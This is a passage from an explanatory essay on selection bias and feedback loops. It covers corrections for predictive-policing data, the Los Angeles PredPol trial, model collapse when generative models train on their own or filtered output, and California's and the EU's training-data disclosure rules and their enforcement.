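Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding some discoveries. The department keeps each one with a probability equal to the chance that the patrol would have gone to the other district. Suppose crime is equally common in both districts, and 900 patrols in A find 90 crimes while 100 patrols in B find 10. The department keeps 10% of the 90 and 90% of the 10, which leaves nine from each. In general, if p_A and p_B are the chances of a visit, new records arrive at the rates

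A: p_A × λ_A × p_B  and  B: p_B × λ_B × p_A

The factor p_A × p_B is the same for both districts, so their records grow in proportion to the true crime rates λ_A and λ_B however the patrols are divided. Inverse probability weighting would have the same aim but keep all the records, giving each district a weighted total of 100.

The correction changes only the data that go into the forecasting software, so a department could apply it to a product whose workings are secret. When Ensign and colleagues applied it to PredPol's algorithm, retrained each day on the previous 180 days of incidents, the forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct split instead of drifting away from it. The correction also needs overlap, so a department whose patrols all go to A would have to send a few to B at random.

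Bias in residents' reports is a separate problem. Suppose 100 crimes occur in each district, and residents report 60 of them in A but only 30 in B, where fewer people trust the police. A system based on reports would send two-thirds of the patrols to A, and discounting discoveries would not change the number of reports from either district. To correct for this, the department would need to know the reporting rates. Surveys of crime victims can estimate them for the whole country, but Lum and Isaac note that no comparable source exists for individual neighbourhoods. Discoveries can be biased in a similar way if officers notice drug dealing on a street corner more easily than in a flat, because the chance that a crime is recorded then depends on more than where the patrol went. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if reports and discoveries do not follow the true crime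 rates.

### A field experiment in Los Angeles

The best field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet on a side, drawn by either the algorithm or a human crime analyst. The choice was random, and the officers did not know which had drawn the map. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on algorithm days with arrests on analyst days. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol.

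The study found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between the algorithm's days and the comparison days. Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on the algorithm's days. Inside the target boxes, there were about twice as many arrests on the algorithm's days (326 against 169), but also about twice as many reported crimes. Arrests per reported crime were similar in two divisions and lower on the algorithm's days in the third (8.5% against 14.9%).

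This is reasonable evidence that switching from the analysts' maps to the algorithm's did not greatly change who was arrested, but the trial could have missed a moderate change inside the boxes. In the Southwest division, Black people accounted for 70% of arrests in the analysts' boxes and 76% in the algorithm's. With so few arrests, the true difference could be from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17. The trial also didn't count stops and searches that ended without an arrest. And if both kinds of map led to biased arrests, comparing them would not reveal the bias.

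The trial also did not test the feedback loop in the urn model. The algorithm's inputs were burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims usually report, so an arrest did not feed back into the forecasts as a drug arrest would. The two kinds of day alternated at random and shared one history of recorded crime, so if patrols had gradually distorted that history, the maps on both kinds of day would have been affected. To detect such a distortion, researchers would have to use the algorithm in some districts and not in others for long enough that their records could diverge. Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to this kind of input and say that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests or crimes that police pursue at their own discretion.

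### Refitting a model to its own output

When a generative model trains on its own output, it can lose variety even if nobody filters the data. The simplest case is a normal distribution with variance σ². Draw n samples from it, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw n samples from that one, and so on. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the samples' own mean, m. Writing μ for the true mean,

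Σ(x_i − m)² = Σ(x_i − μ)² − n(m − μ)²

The first term on the right is nσ² on average. The sample mean has variance σ²/n, so the second term is σ² on average. Dividing by n gives an expected fitted variance of

σ² × (n − 1)/n

Each generation therefore loses 1/n of the variance on average, and after t generations the expected variance is σ²(1 − 1/n)^t. With 100 samples per generation, about 37% of the original variance is expected to remain after 100 generations (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

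Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead of n to remove this bias. The expected variance then stays constant, but Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) explain in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the variance in any single run still goes to zero. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but the product of many such factors is usually less than 1, just as a fall of 10% followed by a rise of 10% leaves 99%. With 100 samples per generation, the median run has lost nearly two-thirds of its variance after 100 generations, while a few runs with increased variance keep the average at 100%.

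Rare words disappear in the same way. If a word does not appear in one generation's sample, the next model gives it a probability of zero and can never produce it again. Suresh and colleagues show that a word that occurs c times in the original text survives k generations with probability at least 1 − e^(−c/k). The probability of surviving ten generations is at least 39% for a word that occurs five times and more than 99.9% for one that occurs 100 times. Random loss is therefore slow when samples are large. With a million samples a generation instead of 100, the normal distribution would lose only 0.01% of its variance in 100 generations.

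### Language models trained on language models

Real models also make systematic errors, which larger samples don't remove. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) named the gradual loss of the original distribution, beginning with rare events, "model collapse". They further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They had this model write a continuation for every 64-token block of the training text, then trained the next model on those continuations. The process ran for nine generations.

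Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better. The model trained on the real articles had a perplexity of 34 on held-out Wikipedia text. When later generations trained on no original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the increase was small. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

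Part of this decline may come from selection among the models' outputs, in addition to random loss. The text was generated with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing them at random, so each generation's training text favoured sequences with high probability under the previous model.

*AI models collapse* also replaced most or all of the data in each generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that data on the web accumulate instead. They trained sequences of language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous data, the error on real test stories rose. When the new stories were added to the original ones and those of all earlier generations, the error stayed level or fell. Models still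 got worse when trained on equally large sets that were entirely synthetic, so the amount of data alone does not explain the difference.

For linear regression they could prove why. If c is the error of a model fitted to the real data, then after n generations

replacing: error = c × n

accumulating: error = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ 1.65c

After ten generations, the error is 10c if each generation's data replace the previous data and 1.55c if the data accumulate. When data accumulate, generation i makes up only 1/i of the pool, so its noise is weighted by 1/i² in the squared error, and the sum of these weights stays bounded however many generations are added.

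Accumulating data bounds the error, but the error may still be up to 65% larger than that of a model trained on the real data alone. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* also reports that, unlike in language models, accumulating data slowed but did not stop the decline in image models trained on photographs of faces. Details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes a case in which accumulating too much synthetic data gave a worse final model than using real data alone.

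Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. *Position* (2025), a survey of the debate, lists eight definitions in the literature, from ever-growing error to loss of variety. It argues that developers' ordinary practices avoid the most widely discussed scenarios, and that deleting all earlier data is unrealistic.

New human writing also keeps arriving. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) studied a normal distribution refitted to a growing pool in which nobody can tell real samples from generated ones. They prove that the estimates converge on the true values if each new batch contains a fixed share of real data, however small, though convergence can be slow. If less than half of each batch is generated, the error in the mean falls about as fast as with real data only. If 90% is generated, ten times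 as many batches reduce the squared error by little more than a third, whereas real data would reduce it by nine-tenths. Labels that separate real from generated data would therefore still be valuable, even though convergence does not require them.

### When people choose which outputs to keep

These reassuring results assume that the generated data are a random sample of the model's output. But people usually publish the outputs they like, and developers filter synthetic data for quality. Qiao, Du and colleagues prove in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) that such selection can cause collapse even when all earlier data are kept for training.

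Suppose each generation produces many samples from a normal distribution and keeps only the half closest to the average. The kept samples have 14% of the variance of the distribution they came from. If every batch is the same size and joins the pool, the pool's variance falls to 57% of the original after one generation, 14% after ten and 2% after 100. All the original data remain in the pool, but after 100 generations they make up only 1/101 of it. Without selection, and with 100 samples a generation, the expected variance would level off at about 98% of the original.

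The general theorem covers any rule that keeps the samples nearest to a preferred target. The samples' average moves to the target, and their variance shrinks roughly as a negative power of the number of generations. The target could be a reviewer's taste, or the patient records of a hospital that checks synthetic records against its own.

Qiao and colleagues tested the hospital version with an image generator. They divided the real images unevenly among ten parties. In each round, they generated four times as many images as they needed and kept a quarter. The table compares the results of different ways of choosing that quarter, measured after ten rounds. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far the generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. Recall measures how much of the real images' variety the generated ones cover, so higher is better.

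| How they chose the images | CIFAR-10 objects: FID | CIFAR-10 objects: recall | CelebA faces: FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 106 | 0.48 | 96 |
| Closest to the centre of the reference images | 116 | 0.35 | 87 |
| To match the spread of the reference images | 115 | 0.47 | 92 |
| Closest to the centre of each cluster of generated images | 102 | 0.40 | 87 |
| By scores from all ten parties together | 71 | 0.58 | 69 |

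On the pictures of objects, two of the three standard filters did worse than random selection, and all three reduced variety. On faces, the filters improved the FID, so a skewed reference is not always harmful. Combining the parties' judgements gave the best results on both kinds of image, without any party sharing its raw images. The accumulated pool left out the original training images, which accounts for part of the decline in every row.

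### How much of the web is machine-written

The strength of the loop for language models depends on how much generated text developers collect. Two search-marketing companies have published widely quoted estimates of how much new web content is machine-written, both based on automatic detectors. Graphite examined 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl and estimated in 2025 that about half of new articles were mostly machine-written. Ahrefs checked 900,000 new pages from April 2025 and detected some machine-written text on 74% of them, but only 2.5% appeared to be entirely machine-written. These figures are more than a year old, and detectors make mistakes. Neither figure measures the share of generated text in a training set, because developers also use older pages and filter out many new ones.

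Generated text can be good training data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, the "real" data in the experiments of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, and models with fewer than 10 million parameters can learn from it to write simple, coherent English. About 40% of the main training mix for Microsoft's phi-4, released in late 2024, was synthetic text, much of it produced with GPT-4o. Phi-4 outscored GPT-4o on tests of graduate-level science and competition mathematics. In both cases, people designed the data for a purpose and a stronger model wrote much of it, so the model being trained got new information from outside, unlike a model that learns from an unfiltered sample of its own output.

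An outside check can also supply information. A developer can have a model attempt mathematics problems and keep only the solutions that reach the known answer. This removes wrong answers, but it also selects for easy problems. If a model solves 90% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones, 100 attempts at each kind leave 90 easy solutions and 10 hard ones, and the share of hard problems falls from half to a tenth. As with the filtered loan records, the 100 correct solutions alone would not show that anything was missing. A developer who recorded every attempt can restore the balance by counting each hard solution nine times, or by making more attempts at the hard problems.

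### What the records have to show

The police loop and the text loop can both be corrected when each data point carries a record of how it arose. For a crime report, the record must show whether a resident or a patrol supplied it and, for a patrol, how likely the department was to send one there that day. The department can log this easily because it makes that decision. For a text, the record must show whether a model wrote it and, ideally, which model and how many other outputs someone discarded. This information tends to get lost because the person who publishes a text usually has no connection with the developer who later collects it. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that AI companies share what they know about the origin of content. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes keeping real human data in the training data as the standard precaution.

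Reweighting can also correct police records more fully than machine-written text. Crimes that patrols discovered are real crimes, and with the right weights they can give a correct picture of both districts. Machine-written text shows what a model produces, so reweighting it cannot recover a rare word or dialect that the model has already lost. A developer who knows which texts are generated can limit their share or check them against an independent source, but needs text written by people to restore the missing words.

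## Training-data disclosure laws: what California and the European Union require

Most of the corrections described so far need a record of how the data arose. Until recently, developers could choose whether to keep such a record and whether to disclose it. California and the European Union now require companies that release generative models to publish a summary of the models' training data. The EU has also passed stricter rules on the data used to develop systems for sensitive decisions.

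### Datasheets

The best-known voluntary form of disclosure is the datasheet. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed that every dataset come with answers to a standard list of questions, much as electronic components come with a sheet that gives their operating limits. Several of the questions concern selection. If the dataset is a sample, its creators state what larger set it comes from, whether they picked cases by a fixed rule or at random, and with what probabilities. They also state whether the sample is representative and how they checked. Other questions cover who collected the data, what those people were paid, how the data were cleaned and labelled, and whether the raw version still exists, so that someone else could redo the cleaning.

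Sony's documentation of FHIBE, the planned collection of photographs, shows how much a developer can disclose about its data. It covers how many images Sony bought and rejected, and how removing suspicious ones changed the mix of people. But few developers disclose this much unless they are required to. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study of the model-sharing site Hugging Face in which only 44.2% of models had a model card, the equivalent document for a model.

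### California's twelve topics

California's law, AB 2013, was originally closer to a compulsory datasheet. As introduced, *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (California Legislature, 2024) covered AI systems in general and required a description of each dataset, including its owner and the dates of its first and last use. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how objections from industry weakened the bill. Legislators replaced "a description" with "a high-level summary", allowed general ranges in place of exact counts, and limited the law to generative AI. It therefore doesn't cover the bail scores, credit models and X-ray classifiers discussed earlier.

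Since 1 January 2026, anyone who offers Californians a generative system, free or paid, has had to post a summary on their own website. The duty covers systems released since 2022, and it applies again whenever a developer substantially modifies one. The statute, which Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* reproduces, lists 12 topics:

- The origin of the data: their sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when the developer collected them and when it first used them.
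- Their content: the number and types of data points, and whether they include personal information, aggregate consumer information, or material under copyright, trademark or patent.
- Their use: how they serve the system's purpose, whether and why the developer cleaned or modified them, and whether it used synthetic data.

The law exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

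A developer can comply without revealing anything about selection. *Responsible Data Management* gives an example from automated hiring, in which women leave the gender field blank more often than men, and the software fills each blank with the most common answer. Suppose that 500 men and 500 women apply, and that 5% of the men and 25% of the women leave the field blank. The data then show 475 men, 375 women and 150 blanks. The software records all 150 blanks as men, so the applicants appear to be 62.5% male. A developer that trained a generative system on such data could truthfully report that it had filled in missing values to make the data complete, and the law would not require it to report how this changed the proportions of men and women.

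### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty on providers of general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks. Under Article 53(1)(d), they must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. Unlike California, the EU prescribes the summary's form, using a six-page template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. Blankvoort and colleagues describe its three parts. The first identifies the model and the types of data. The second divides the sources into public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and other sources. The third covers how the provider respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

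The field for crawled websites could be the most informative. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that providers must list the top 10% of the domain names they crawled, but the template doesn't make clear whether to rank text, images and other types of content separately or together. Even a complete list of the top 10% would probably leave out many small sites, including some whose writing is already scarce in web corpora.

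The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of older models have until 2 August 2027, and if they cannot recover some of the information, they must say so and explain why.

### Article 10 and high-risk systems

Article 10 of the AI Act is much closer to what a statistician would want. It covers high-risk systems, which include software for credit scoring, hiring and some uses in criminal justice. Providers must have procedures covering where the data came from, how staff labelled and cleaned them, and what the provider assumes they measure. The developer of the hospital software that used cost as a label would have had to state its assumption that cost measures illness. Providers must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could lead to discrimination, especially where a system's output influences its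 future inputs, as in predictive policing.

The data must be "sufficiently representative" and have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Only this one of the three rules refers to a target population. The Act does not define "sufficiently" or require providers to publish the results of their checks.

Article 10 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed the high-risk rules, probably until December 2027. Negotiators were discussing that date when talks broke down in the spring, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. Reuters (2026) reported a provisional deal on 7 May that included a delay, and according to Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026), the resulting amendments pushed back some of the Act's timelines.

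### Six questions for OpenAI

OpenAI has published summaries under both laws. Its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all OpenAI systems in under 300 words. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) uses the EU template to cover one model in seven pages. The table compares their contents with the information a statistician would need to judge or correct selection bias.

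| | California summary | EU summary |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | Not stated | Not stated, beyond an aim of broad coverage |
| Sampling frame | Broad kinds of source, such as public data and users | Common Crawl and sites open to OpenAI's crawler, with types of site but no names |
| Inclusion rule | Not stated | Respects opt-outs and uses a US government list of piracy sites; quality rules not stated |
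| Inclusion probabilities | Not stated | Not stated |
| Labelling process | Mentions human trainers | Mentions vendors and professionals who create data, but not their instructions |
| Later filtering | "A variety of techniques" | Names deduplication, keyword rules and classifiers, but not what they removed |

Neither document fully answers any of the six questions. The EU summary partly answers those on the sampling frame, the inclusion rule and later filtering, so the EU template produced more information than California's open-ended list. Both give the amount of data only roughly ("trillions of tokens" in one and more than 10 trillion tokens of text in the other).

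The phrase "filtered for quality and safety" in OpenAI's EU summary would also accurately describe C4's word list, which removed 42% of documents in African American English and 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Nobody could detect that imbalance from the phrase alone. A developer who knew the two rates could restore the original balance by counting each remaining African American English document 1/0.58 = 1.72 times and each remaining White-aligned English document 1/0.938 = 1.07 times. This reweighting would still not recover the pages removed for containing a listed word.

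In the longer form, OpenAI names GPTBot as its crawler but dates the crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, so some of the pages must have come from someone else's crawl, perhaps Common Crawl's. OpenAI also names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that wrote synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra. This is part of the information needed to track machine-written text, but OpenAI does not say what share of the training data was synthetic or how many outputs it discarded.

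### Compliance and enforcement

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin looks for and grades the training-data summaries that the EU requires. Blankvoort and colleagues, who developed the lab's system of 242 checks, had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. By 7 August, the lab had found 39, and no provider had named the websites it crawled (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

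By early December the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 training-data summaries. It could find none for 46 models that it thought needed one. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* lists grades for 64 of the 80 summaries. Some of the highest went to Pleias, a small French company, and to Switzerland's publicly funded Apertus project. Every graded model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta received a C or C+ for transparency and a C or D+ for usefulness.

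Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores large developers out of 100 on many kinds of disclosure, gives a baseline from before enforcement. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025, although changes in the questions and the companies scored may explain part of the drop. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, notes that the composition of training data was among the areas the index found least open.

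The surge in EU summaries coincided with the Commission gaining enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now restrict a model's access to the market or fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*) and dealt with safety and copyright. Receiving a request does not mean that a company has broken the law.

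California's law has weaker enforcement, since it names no agency and sets no penalty of its own. Shen and colleagues expect the state's attorney general to rely on the Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue too, but they must show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure. An author whose books a company used without permission might not meet that test.

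### xAI's challenge

In December 2025 xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, asked a federal court to block AB 2013. It argued that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, takes trade secrets in violation of the Fifth, and is too vague. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continued. He found that the required summaries were likely to be commercial speech, which the government can regulate more freely than other speech, and that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. The appeal concerns only whether to block enforcement during the case, and the duty to disclose remains in force.

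The two sides disagree mainly about how much detail the law demands. California's lawyers say it requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. xAI replies that even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect. OpenAI's short summary supports California, since a competitor could learn very little from it. But the statute's list of 12 topics begins with "including, but not limited to", and appeal judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. If California answers that a few vague paragraphs are enough, the law is little threat to trade secrets, but it also helps consumers less.

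Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad decision for xAI could nullify transparency laws beyond those on training data, including future ones.

### The case for summaries and the case against detail

Summaries can be useful even if they don't allow anyone to correct a bias. A website owner needs to know the name of a company's crawler to bar it in robots.txt. The EU template requires companies to give that name, though the AI Accountability Lab found that Mistral had left it out. A buyer can learn whether a developer trains on customers' conversations. Regulators and journalists can check what a developer has published and ask about omissions. For example, the lab noted that xAI's EU summary for Grok described no measures to remove child sexual abuse material.

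Developers have reasons to disclose less. Data selection can be a competitive advantage, because two companies that start from the same crawl can end up with very different models by filtering it differently. That is a better argument for keeping filters secret than sources. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that companies may be reluctant to admit that they all rely on essentially the same public data. If so, competitors would learn little from a list of sources, though copyright holders might be interested in it.

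The risk of lawsuits is probably a stronger motive. Shen and colleagues point out that a candid summary can help someone sue under copyright or privacy law, where the company may be liable for much more than the penalty for disclosing too little. In December 2025 an OpenAI representative urged California legislators not to go further by making developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). Privacy is a good reason not to publish users' conversations, but it does not justify withholding the names of large websites or the share of documents that a filter removed.

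Orr objects for a different reason. A longer list of contents would still not show why a company included some data and left out other data. Developers make these choices by trial and error but later document the process as orderly, which hides the points at which someone could have objected. For instance, outsiders do not know how the main companies set the order in which their crawlers fetch pages.

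Knowing the rule used to filter data matters more for correcting a bias than knowing the reason for the rule. The bank could correct its filtered loan records without knowing why defaulters had been removed. But the reason helps people judge whether the rule was sensible. Someone who knew that C4's developers had used a word list, but not that the list came from work on search suggestions, would have had less cause to question it.

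### Audits and records made during collection

Confidential access could give auditors much of this information without making it public. Shen and colleagues match each aim of disclosure to the access it requires. An author needs a way to query the training set to find out whether it includes a particular book, and no current law provides one. An auditor needs the whole training set, or a large random sample of it, to judge whether the data are representative. The company could keep the sample on its own computers and let the auditor publish only percentages.

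The sample would have to be large. African American English makes up about 0.07% of C4, so 10,000 random documents would contain about seven examples, and the auditor could conclude only that the true share was probably between 0.03% and 0.14%. A sample of the finished training set would also contain only documents that had passed every filter. To measure a filter's effect, the auditor needs documents from before and after it, so the developer has to keep some of the discarded documents. This need not take much storage. Keeping one in 100,000 of the 1.1 billion English pages that C4's developers started with would have meant storing 11,000 pages.

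Even a thorough audit of the training data would not show whether a model is biased. Shen and colleagues point out that a model can work well for under-represented groups if the developer gives them more weight during training, and that representative data do not guarantee an unbiased model. Auditors therefore also need to know how the developer weighted the data and to test the model itself.

Developers can make these records most easily while they filter the data. *Responsible Data Management* warns that routine steps, such as keeping only certain postcodes or joining two tables of patients, can unintentionally change the proportions of groups. A developer who logged those proportions before and after each step would notice the change in time to fix it. The log would also be harder to tidy up afterwards than the kind of retrospective account that Orr criticises.

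There is little evidence yet that compulsory disclosure changes how developers collect data. The EU figures suggest that the prospect of fines can lead developers to publish summaries, but not that it makes the summaries detailed or changes the training sets. Shen and colleagues report a discouraging result from food labels. When American law began to require sesame on allergen labels, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalized for reporting too much than too little. OpenAI's statements that its data "may be protected by copyright" and "may include personal information" are similarly low-risk for the company, because they would be true of almost any large collection of web pages.
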